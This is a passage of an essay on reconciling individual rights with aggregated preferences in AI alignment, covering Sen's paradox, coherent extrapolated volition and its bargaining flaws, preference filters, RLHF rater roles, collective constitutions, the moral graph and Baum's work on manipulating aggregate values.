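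Game forms make the idea more precise. A game form specifies a set of permitted strategies *M*<sub>*i*</sub> for each person *i* and a function *g* that gives the outcome for every combination of strategies. In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura define having a right as being free to choose among one's permitted strategies. A right in this sense is control over one's own action, and its definition does not refer to preferences. Sen's rights do depend on preferences, because they require society to reject *y* if the right-holder prefers *x* to *y* and *x* is available.

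Sen's condition and the game-form account differ when Ann wants her walls to match Bob's and he wants his to differ from hers. Suppose each chooses a colour without knowing the other's choice, and the colours turn out different. Ann would rather have painted her walls to match, so her right is violated under Sen's condition, extended to all such pairs. On the game-form account, nobody has violated her right, because she painted her walls the colour she chose.

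*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the actions in Sen's example are not independent, because at most one of Prude and Lewd can read the single copy of the book, whereas everyone can paint their own bathroom. The rules must therefore say who is offered the book first. If a librarian offers it to Prude first and to Lewd only if Prude declines, Prude will take it, because he knows Lewd would otherwise accept. If she offers it to Lewd first, Lewd will take it, because he knows Prude would decline. Nobody forces either man to read it, but the librarian determines who does by choosing the order.

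Game forms don't remove the conflict with unanimity either. When Ann and Bob care most about each other's walls, free choice still produces the combination that both like less. Gotoh and colleagues cite proofs by Pattanaik and others of several variants of Sen's theorem for game forms. They also stress that the theorists who introduced this account were trying to describe rights more accurately, not to remove the paradox.

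In a 1992 reply, Sen objected that a game form's general structure matters less than which strategies it permits and why. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place with no settled convention. A game form can let the smoker smoke despite the other's objection or let the non-smoker forbid it, and the formalism gives no basis for choosing between them. Farrell accepted that deciding which matters are private would involve value judgements and political disputes.

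Gotoh and colleagues respond by treating the assignment of rights as a social choice. They let people rank pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the procedure that leads to it, so that people can value a procedure as well as its result. The woman, for example, could rank a year's leave that she chose above the same year's leave arranged by her assistant. They identify conditions under which a society can combine these rankings, satisfy a Pareto condition and still leave everybody in control of purely personal matters. The approach moves unanimity to an earlier stage, where people agree on rules before they know which preferences the rules will have to handle, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still like the results once they know those preferences.

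### What an AI designer has to choose

Suppose the woman and her brother share an assistant that sends her letters and orders his cigarettes. She wants to resign but cares more that he stops smoking. He wants to smoke but cares more that she stays in her job. Each gets 1 point for having their way about their own life and 2 points for having their way about the other's.

| Outcome | Her score | His score | Total |
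|---|---|---|---|
| she resigns, he smokes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| she resigns, he stops | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| she stays, he smokes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| she stays, he stops | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An assistant that maximises the total will hold back the letter and stop ordering cigarettes, which both siblings prefer to each getting their own way. A designer could try to protect their rights by multiplying the points people get from their own lives by a weight, *k*. Her resignation then adds *k* to the total, and her staying adds her brother's 2, so she can leave if *k* is greater than 2. If her parents feel as he does, *k* has to be greater than 6. Treating rights as weights makes them easy to combine with other goals, but enough disapproving relatives can outweigh any *k* the designer chooses, so no one is guaranteed the final decision about their own life.

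Weighting works well in some cases. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers a liberalism condition that makes society follow one person's preference between options that don't change anyone else's utility. It proves that a weighted sum of utilities can satisfy both this condition and a limited Pareto condition, given a further requirement on attitudes to uncertainty. But the liberalism condition doesn't cover the resignation, because resigning affects the brother's utility. It protects people only in choices that nobody else minds, where they are least likely to need protection.

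Knowing how strongly people feel would not necessarily help. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) criticises aligning AI systems purely with observed human preferences. To escape the framework in which aggregation is impossible, it suggests a prescriptive approach, in which the combined ranking may also depend on outside factors. It also recommends gathering information about how strong people's preferences are. In the siblings' case the strongest preferences are the nosy ones, so this information would count against both rights. An outside principle could protect the rights, but only if the designer let it override what both siblings prefer.

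Rights can be reconciled with the Pareto condition if information about welfare is used to decide when they give way. Suzumura proved this for a rule under which a person cannot insist on *x* over *y* if *y* is at least as good for whoever is worst off. In one of his examples, a disabled man is worse off than his neighbour in every outcome. The rule selects the best outcome for the disabled man, while one solution that relies on a liberal neighbour selects the worst. To use such a rule, an assistant would have to compare how well off different people are. The woman could also lose the final say over her job whenever her decision would hurt somebody worse off.

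Treating rights as vetoes over pairs of outcomes is closest to Sen's own account. If the woman would rather resign with everything else the same, the assistant would have to reject any outcome in which she stays, and her brother would have a similar veto about smoking. That leaves only the outcome in which she resigns and he smokes, so the designer has to let the system disregard their shared preference for the one in which she stays and he doesn't smoke. If their preferences were conditional, like those of Ann and Bob in the matching case, the vetoes could eliminate every outcome. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) applies the same idea to ranking the input features that matter most to a machine learning model's prediction. It compares each model to someone with a "right" to determine the ranking, and these rights conflict when the models disagree. People's vetoes are harder to handle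 because they depend on what people prefer, so a designer may be tempted to let the assistant estimate those preferences and exercise the vetoes for them.

Limits on permitted actions avoid that difficulty. The assistant sends the letter if the woman tells it to and orders cigarettes if her brother tells it to. It may not do otherwise because of anyone's preferences, including theirs, so it doesn't need to estimate them. It can still mention that each sibling might accept a trade, which they are free to make. This fits the woman's power and immunity better than weights or vetoes do, because neither other people's preferences nor a forecast of her own can replace her instruction. But the assistant must sometimes help bring about an outcome that both siblings would have preferred to avoid. Its designer also keeps some of the librarian's influence, because the assistant still has to ask somebody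 first.

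## Preferences about how other people should live

An assistant that added up the siblings' scores would have overruled both of them, because each cared more about the other's life than about their own. Ronald Dworkin called preferences about how other people live or are treated "external preferences". Sen's theorem showed that they can conflict with individual rights even when everybody shares them, and their number grows as an AI system draws on more people. Besides the woman with the letter, billions of people might have a view on whether women should leave secure jobs for religious communities. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) draws on everyone alive, so it has to deal with all these views.

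### What CEV would extrapolate

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a very powerful AI would predict what people in general would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed.

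The change most relevant to hostile wishes is making people more like who they wish they were. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. An AI that could inspect his mind finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, Fred disowns the desire. This reasoning would not exclude a hatred that he still approved of after thinking it over.

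Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation of a person's wishes can be unreliable. It has "spread" if the result is unpredictable, and "muddle" if the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. It has "distance" if the result would be hard to explain to the actual person. Wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

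Where people's wishes do not cohere, the AI should leave matters alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a runaway AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should save their lives and let them choose their own pizza. These rules on agreement protect minorities, but the protection could disappear at the first revision. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules while he was still writing the 2004 text, deciding that they might make it too hard for people to replace the original design with a better one and so should not necessarily be part of it.

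He also gives a reason to expect hostile wishes to lose. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This cancelling works when the two sides hate each other about equally. If nine people in ten despise a small sect whose members wish them no harm, only the sect's wish to be left alone counts against their hatred.

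### Reflecting alone or growing up together

People influence one another, and Yudkowsky hoped the extrapolation would capture the social forces that make them kinder. He did not want to model the person someone would become by making all her decisions alone in a padded cell. A designer could instead predict each person's reflection separately and combine the results. The two methods can give different answers, as in an invented example where the woman's family votes on whether she may join the community.

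| How they reflect | Woman | Brother | Mother | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | go | stop her | stop her | she stays, by two votes to one |
| Together, and her family comes to understand her | go | let her decide | let her decide | she goes |
| Together, and she gives in to them | stay | stop her | stop her | she stays, unanimously |

If she and her family each reflect alone, she loses the vote, but her objection is still on record, and a rule that gave her a veto could act on it. If they reflect together and she gives in, she no longer has an objection that a veto could protect. She has the same formal standing as the others, but part of the view she contributes is theirs. Whether this wrongs her depends on whether they persuaded her or wore her down, and we can't tell which by counting the final views. Reflecting together can also help her, because her family may stop wanting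 to interfere. Small differences in who talks to whom could determine which of these outcomes occurs, so this is another way an extrapolation can be indeterminate.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post by Thomas Cederborg, identifies a deeper difference between extrapolating a person and extrapolating a group. A person wants things before anyone extrapolates her, so she can object that the result misrepresents her. Billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements, have no common view until a designer chooses a rule for combining theirs, so humanity as a whole cannot object that the designer chose the wrong rule. Individuals still can, and some rules would give nearly all of them reason to.

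### Delegates who bargain

The 2004 text does not specify exactly how to weigh wishes that are strongly held against wishes that many people share. Arbital refers to a "parliamentary model", under which a small group can use most of its influence on the issue it cares about most. Vegans, for example, could secure protection for animals without controlling the AI, because hardly anyone else would gain much from hurting animals.

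Bostrom (2009) proposed the model in *Moral uncertainty* for one person unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so a majority cannot ignore everyone else. Unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) instead recommends a real lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning.

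In Yudkowsky's proposal, which borrows this model, the delegates represent people instead of theories. If they reach no deal, each votes for what their own person most wants and expects an equal chance of deciding everything. Delegates therefore compare every possible deal with a fallback in which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator.

Cederborg objects that this fallback rewards people who want others to suffer. Some people may believe on principle that heretics deserve severe punishment. Reflection need not change this belief, because it may not rest on a factual mistake or on a feeling they regret. Their delegates will press for punishment, and other delegates will make large concessions to avoid even a small chance of it, so people who want worse treatment for others can demand more. The heretics cannot stop the AI from adopting a preference about what happens to them, and can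 only bargain over how far it goes. Cederborg adds that this flaw is easy to miss in Bostrom's original setting, because moral theories seldom require harming other theories.

### What the threat is worth

To illustrate the threat with invented numbers, suppose 1 per cent of people want everyone else severely punished, and the other 99 per cent want nobody punished. The table gives the value of each outcome to someone in the 99 per cent.

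| How bad severe punishment is | No punishment | Lesser punishment | Severe punishment | Fallback | Accept the lesser punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly worse than the lesser one | 0 | −100 | −20,000 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−20,000) = −200 | yes |
| Only slightly worse | 0 | −100 | −120 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−120) = −1.2 | no |

The 99 per cent would agree to be punished if severe punishment is worth −20,000, because a certain −100 is then better than the fallback. If severe punishment is worth −120, they would rather risk the fallback.

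One reply to Cederborg, based on this, is that people's utilities are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for someone. If the lesser punishment is already near that limit, threatening something worse adds little pressure. More generally, if a fraction *p* of people make the threat and the worst possible outcome is worth −*B*, the others will never accept a guaranteed loss greater than *pB*. With *B* at 120, the most they would accept is 1.2 if 1 per cent of people are hostile and 24 if 20 per cent are. A bound therefore limits what hostile people can extract but doesn't eliminate it.

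Cederborg denies that the two punishments would be close in value. The lesser punishment might be the worst thing its victims could imagine, but a superhuman intelligence trying to hurt them could think of something far worse. If a designer imposed a limit anyway, people who regard severe punishment as two hundred times worse than the lesser kind would have an AI that treated it as only a fifth worse.

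Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital article in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the hostile 1 per cent the entire future in return for being left unharmed, an outcome worth 0 to them. He considered this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

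The calculations show which deals people would accept, but not which one the delegates would choose. If severe punishment is worth −20,000 to the 99 per cent, they would prefer any penalty they value above −200 to the fallback. The hostile 1 per cent might also settle for much less than the lesser punishment. If they value severe punishment at 100 and no punishment at 0, their own fallback is worth only 1, so they would gain from a mild penalty that they value at 5, or from extra resources worth as much to them. The outcome would depend on who makes offers and whether delegates can commit to threats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) complain in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the parliamentary approach is so underspecified that it is largely unclear how it would behave.

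### Changing the rule for combining preferences

Removing the random fallback would take away the hostile minority's advantage, but it would also remove the majority's reason to compromise. Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like the other 49 per cent to suffer. If the option with the most votes wins, the AI makes them suffer. In ordinary politics, a majority with such a weak preference would probably leave the others alone, because persecuting them could start a civil war. A sufficiently powerful AI could persecute them without that risk.

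Another possibility is to keep the fallback but let delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that no option would pass, because among billions of people somebody will object to anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing. This is too strong if the baseline is a world in which the AI does nothing, since inaction would then leave nobody worse off. But the test might well rule out every other option, because a single person who thinks heretics should suffer is worse off, by his own standards, whenever their lives improve.

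Instead of bargaining, a designer could also add up everyone's utilities after rescaling each person's to have the same variance, which is meant to give everybody an equal say. But suppose one man's utility is 1 for a single outcome out of *N* and 0 for all the others. Its standard deviation is about 1/√*N*, so after rescaling, his preferred outcome is worth about √*N* more to him than any other. For a person whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the whole range is only about 3.5 after rescaling, so eight billion such people could together lose at most 28 billion. If there are 10<sup>24</sup> possible outcomes, the one man's preference is worth a trillion, and he gets his way even if his outcome is the worst one for everyone else.

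### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg concludes that changing the rule for combining preferences does not address what matters to an individual, which is how the AI comes to have preferences about her. He describes Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he not be like this, nobody has any view about autonomy, and the AI could alter him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would alter Dave, whereas one that gives each person a meaningful say over the AI's preferences about them would leave him alone. Cederborg infers that no AI can do both. The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but he stipulates that nobody values autonomy, and a real group might want each member to have such a say.

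His remedy is to count a preference about someone only if it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. In the numerical example, delegates could no longer vote for punishment, so the 99 per cent would see their fallback rise from −200 to 0 and would have no reason to make concessions.

The rule is much harder to apply to parents. An infant cannot approve of anything, but the rule rightly counts her parents' wish for her to grow up healthy. However, it also counts the wishes of the woman's parents, who want her to stay at the hospital for her own good, although she objects. The rule protects her from people who wish her harm, but it does not stop people who think they know what is good for her. A fanatic could also satisfy it by claiming that punishment saves the heretic's soul. Requiring that the wish serve her well-being as she sees it would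 exclude these cases, but then the welfare condition would add little to the requirement that she approve. And if the AI predicts whether she "would" approve, her answer is again being worked out for her.

How the rule treats preferences about animals depends on whom it protects. If it protects only humans, it counts without restriction both an activist's wish that pigs not suffer and someone else's wish that they suffer. If it also protects pigs, it counts the activist's wish, which expresses concern for them, and excludes the wish to hurt them. But the activist probably also wants farmers to stop keeping pigs in cages. That preference is also about the farmers, who don't approve of it, and it doesn't express concern for them. Unless the rule specifies how to treat a preference about two parties, the farmers can block this one. Slave owners could block a wish that they free their slaves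 in the same way.

Suppose a factory pollutes a river. The people downstream want the owner to stop, but the owner would not approve of the AI counting that wish. They could say instead that they want clean water, which is a preference about their own lives. But a fanatic could restate his wish in the same way, by saying he wants to live in a world where heretics get what they deserve. A designer could distinguish the two cases by asking whether people would be satisfied if the other person's situation no longer affected them. The people downstream would be satisfied if a treatment plant cleaned the water before it reached them, whereas the fanatic would not be satisfied even if he never met or heard of another heretic. However, this test would also exclude a distant stranger's wish that the owner stop poisoning his neighbours, unless the rule lets concern for the victims outweigh the owner's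 disapproval.

### Dworkin, Harsanyi and Goodin

Philosophers proposed filtering out such preferences long before anyone suggested extrapolating humanity's wishes. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He thought utilitarianism was attractive because it seemed to treat everyone as an equal, and that counting external preferences undermines that equality. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some non-swimmers vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers get extra support because others think well of them. Someone whom others despise would lose support in the same way.

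H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice in such a case. The swimmer and her admirer each have one, and ignoring the admirer's would treat him as less than an equal. Dworkin later replied that the count cannot be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences should matter less, because that wish contradicts the equality the count is based on. This is a good answer for wishes about other people's standing, but it is less clear that it applies to the admirer or to parents who want their child to be happy.

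Dworkin also thought personal and external preferences are often impossible to separate in practice. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own life, but it probably depends on his contempt for other people. Dworkin therefore relied on rights, which would take a decision away from the majority when external preferences are likely to determine it. A system that could inspect people's motives, as Yudkowsky imagines, might be able to separate the two kinds of preference, but it would have to judge the motives behind everybody's wishes.

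John Harsanyi excluded a narrower set of preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he based social utility on people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have with full information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He then excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, so he evidently did not expect these conditions to remove them. He argued that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality does not. One objection is that the exclusion adds a moral judgement to the theory, since a sadist's wish is a preference like any other. Another is that hostile feelings are sometimes justified, as when a worker resents an employer who cheats him.

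The table applies the three filters to some of the examples, reading each filter literally.

| Preference | Cederborg | Dworkin | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wants clean water for herself | counts | counts | counts |
| Parents want their adult daughter to keep her job, for her own good | counts | excluded | counts |
| A man wants religious communities closed because he disapproves of them | excluded, unless the members approve | excluded | probably counts |
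| A believer wants heretics punished because he thinks justice requires it | excluded, unless the heretics approve | excluded | unclear, since he may feel no malice |

Only Dworkin's filter excludes the parents' preferences about the woman's job, and to do so it excludes well-meaning preferences about other people's lives as well as hostile ones. Harsanyi's filter works least well in the case that worries Cederborg, because it excludes preferences based on their motive, and a sincere fanatic may not wish anyone harm.

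In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin defended filtering preferences before anyone adds them up, rather than relying only on rights to block certain results afterwards. He argued partly that filtering can respect people, because they have preferences about their own preferences and may not want some of their wishes to count. He also thought people do some of the filtering themselves when they take part in public decisions, since they have to defend what they want to others. But having to defend a wish in public may change only what people say, and preferences about preferences give no reason to ignore a wish that someone is proud of. CEV relies on the same kind of filtering when it extrapolates people towards who they wish they were, so it filters out Fred's hatred, which he is ashamed of, but not the unashamed fanatic's.

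### Who installs the filter

Yudkowsky considered adding a filter or a list of rights to CEV but decided against it. When a correspondent worried that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, he agreed that this was a real possibility, and said that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them. He argued that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world on behalf of their own morality. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway, but he would not include one at the start, "for I am not that wise".

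He gave a similar reason for not letting the AI follow each person's volition separately. If the collective decides first, it can hand control to individuals later, but if individuals have control from the start, nobody can correct a mistake in how the programmers divided it among them. One of his examples was an infant, whose wishes, if extrapolated without regard to anyone else's, might not include becoming an ordinary adult.

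A collective start can also be irreversible, which weakens the argument from caution. If the 80 per cent vote to remove the others from the process, they cannot vote themselves back in. In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only stop it or let it proceed.

Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who helped build it, and use these to approve or reject the result for everyone. If the result was rejected, the AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare and wishes if it had unchecked power. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion, but it tests what people would do with power instead of what they feel. It would remove fanatics who care nothing for heretics, but perhaps not those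 who believe they punish heretics for the heretics' own good. The check also gives the builders a veto that nobody else has.

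## How AI developers gather endorsement and what they leave to the user

Nobody can extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, so a developer who wants public endorsement for an AI system has to ask actual people. The developer must decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. It could also leave some questions to the individual user. If it leaves none, a system trained to give the publicly favoured reply will give that reply to the woman with the resignation letter, whatever she thinks of it.

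### Combining preferences or agreeing on roles

Developers who train one model on feedback from many people are making a collective choice, whether or not they describe it that way. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to make this choice, and expect that doing so will produce fairer systems, more accurate answers on matters of fact and wider public acceptance.

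Social choice theory does not supply one correct rule. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He proved that such a rule makes one person a dictator if it follows unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how people rank those two. The usual way to avoid this is to let the group's ranking of two options depend partly on how people rank a third. Many rules do this, and they can produce different results from the same rankings. The table takes the numbers from an example by Conitzer and colleagues and applies them to three ways an assistant might answer requests like the woman's.

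| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | write the letter | ask questions | suggest a delay |
| 4 | write the letter | suggest a delay | ask questions |
| 9 | ask questions | suggest a delay | write the letter |
| 4 | suggest a delay | write the letter | ask questions |
| 2 | suggest a delay | ask questions | write the letter |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Under this rule, suggesting a delay wins with 25 points, ahead of asking questions with 24 and writing the letter with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the delay, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices. Writing the letter then beats asking questions by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Twelve people prefer writing to asking, 13 prefer asking to delaying, and 15 prefer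 delaying to writing. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, and asking questions wins. A designer who had seen the rankings could therefore get any of the three replies by choosing the rule.

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss rules that do not return a single winner. Some produce a lottery over responses, and others pick a small set that the assistant could present as a list. Both give minority preferences some influence over the result. For the woman, a list is much better than a lottery because it lets her choose, whereas under a lottery the assistant would write her letter on some evenings and refuse on others.

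Ideally, in their view, everyone affected by a system would have a say. Where that is impractical, developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint representatives. This is a sensible way to decide who has a say in a system that millions use, but in a single conversation it would also give a say to the woman's parents, her brother and the hospital.

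*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects aggregating preferences as a goal. It argues that preference data mix different kinds of judgement. A rater asked which reply is less harmful may pick the one she likes better overall, and the data will not show which judgement she made. It also argues that maximising an aggregate is computationally intractable and gives people an incentive to misstate what they want. The paper proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in the system. A general-purpose assistant would be held to an ideal of what a good assistant does.

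This could protect the woman better than a count of opinions. People who think she should keep her job might still agree that an assistant, like a secretary, should send the letters it is told to send. But they might not. The hospital may want an assistant that protects its staffing, and some families will want one that discourages rash decisions. If negotiation fails, somebody has to choose a rule for settling the matter, which brings back the problems of social choice. If the designer instead works out what everyone could accept, nobody has actually agreed, which is the difficulty Enoch examined in hypothetical consent. Conitzer and colleagues could put standards for roles on the ballot, so the two papers are closer than they look and disagree mainly about what to ask people.

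### What raters are there to do

Most people who have given feedback so far are paid raters, and companies have seldom explained why the raters' judgements should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three answers in the technical literature.

| Role of the raters | Why their judgement counts | Whom to recruit | If they disagree with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | it stands in for the designers' own judgement | people likely to judge as the designers would | the designers may overrule them |
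| Evidence | it helps to establish a fact, or what a community thinks | people who know the subject, or a cross-section of the community | the designers have reason to change their minds |
| Authority | the raters represent the public | a random or representative sample | the designers have reason to comply, even if unpersuaded |

OpenAI's researchers openly used raters as an extension of themselves. In 2022 they wrote of an early instruction-following model that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Coyne classes these raters' judgements as evidence, though he notes that they were less independent because the company also ran a channel for discussing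 hard cases.

Authority is the hardest of the three roles to establish. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has any. A group might gain it by representing the population, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the company also agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. He warns that a company could claim such a group's backing while screening out raters who disagree with it, and so appear to have passed responsibility to the public while keeping control.

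Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply her own standard, the company's or her community's. Raters will guess differently, so the training data will mix answers to several questions. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the task into parts and deciding the raters' role in each.

Different groups can help with different parts of the woman's request. A pensions specialist can supply evidence on whether a reply states the rules correctly. Staff can apply the company's view of a suitable tone. A representative sample of the public might have authority over whether assistants should mention alternatives that nobody asked about. None of these groups has authority over whether she should resign, since even a perfectly representative sample would be judging on behalf of the public, and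 she claims that this decision does not belong to the public.

### Public votes on principles

A developer can also ask people for principles and have a model compare the responses. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, a language model repeatedly revises its own answer, each time to fit a principle from a written list. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its verdicts become data for further training. Conitzer and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers admitted choosing the first principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way".

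Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, let members of the public choose the principles. Participants used Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The method favoured statements supported across groups with different opinions over those with the most total votes. Coyne sees this as a real change in whose judgement counts, because the model extends the views of a representative group rather than those of the designers.

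Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) are more critical in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, though they were proposing a rival method. They point out that the statements that gained support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". A vote for the first reveals little about what the voter values. The second, taken literally, would stop an assistant from telling the woman to check her pension before she resigns. Other principles, such as one favoring the response with the most good qualities, were too vague to decide between two replies.

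The format also requires little reflection. People can read and react to what others have written, but a vote records only their agreement with a sentence, without their reasons. Requiring support across clusters stops one large bloc from dictating the result, but it also eliminates a view that one small group holds strongly and nobody else shares. Members of that group then use a model trained on principles that other people preferred.

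### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a procedure that would make people think before they answered. They call the result a moral graph, and participants build it in steps:

1. Each participant chooses one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January had.
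2. A chatbot running on the model GPT-4 asks the participant what an assistant should consider when it replies. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot may ask what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it herself, or how someone she admires would choose.
3. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", a list of what she pays attention to when she acts on the value. The list omits merely practical criteria. Someone choosing where to meet an old friend may check that a restaurant is open, but only her concern for intimacy would go on the card. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.
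4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and say whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that context only.

In this procedure, one value counts as "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because it clarifies what was important about the old value or because it balances that value with something else. The procedure then finds the winning values using PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's ranking.

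Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Ninety-seven per cent arrived at a values card, including some who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". About 89 per cent felt well represented. A similar share thought their own value was fairly placed, after seeing one neighbouring value that others considered wiser and one they considered less wise. Seventy per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. The method scored higher than Pol.is exercises that the researchers ran for comparison on all the survey questions they considered relevant to legitimacy.

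In 60 conversations, the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ordering as the researchers added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This suggests that the graph can reflect relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance. However, the result covers only one value on one topic, so more evidence is needed to show that the pattern holds generally.

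Participants probably reflected more than people who vote on statements. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could check this by showing some participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. The check is worth running because people in Strandberg's experiments adopted opinions that they had merely been led to defend. The participants' satisfaction also applies only to the procedure and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could say whether people would endorse the model's behaviour.

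A dissenter keeps more than she would in a vote on principles, because her card stays in the graph, where anyone can see it and trace which judgements placed another value above it. Where no agreement emerges, which happened in about 4 per cent of cases, the researchers leave a gap and the model has discretion. For irreconcilable disputes, they suggest separate personalised models or an ordinary vote. When one value wins, though, the model follows it for everybody. "Informed Autonomy" would presumably lead an assistant to help the girl make up her own mind. She would be treated this way because 500 strangers approved of it, and another 500 might have preferred a value that sends her to her elders.

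### Changing who counts

All these procedures take the participants and their values as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers how someone might deliberately change either. If an AI system follows the combined values of everyone alive, a person could shift it toward his own values by persuading those who disagree or by killing them. The combined values alone would not show which method he had used.

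Baum extends the example to two countries, one of which spends its money on AI research and the other on weapons. The first builds a very powerful system and programs it to serve the values of all living people. The second then destroys the first, so the system serves only the survivors' values. A country might consider such an attack worthwhile if it otherwise expected to live permanently under values it rejected. Past killings also remove people's values from the count, even if no one intended that effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to future generations and the non-human world, and that genocide has reduced the influence of these values in a count of present opinion.

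Less violent methods work too. An employer can refuse time off to vote, and a campaign can tell opposing voters the wrong date. If AI systems ever gain standing, someone could make many copies of one that shares his views. Designers have the easiest methods, since they can admit only people likely to agree with them, ask loaded questions or choose a rule that favors the result they want. Several defensible rules gave different answers to the request for a resignation letter, so a designer could pick one for its result and then defend it on principle. The problem also affects ordinary training, where, as Klingefjord and colleagues note, an outsider could bribe the small group of raters.

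Some attempts to change the result of aggregating people's values are welcome. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who counted, and teaching ethics changes what people value. Baum argues that designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they cannot take it from the collective's own values, because the influence changes those values. One possible standard is existing law, but not every country makes its laws by a fair process. Another is whether the change improves the rules about who counts. Under that standard, killing people is neutral if the rule counts all living adults, because the rule stays the same when they die. Condemning the killing therefore requires an ethical theory that does not depend on who is counted.

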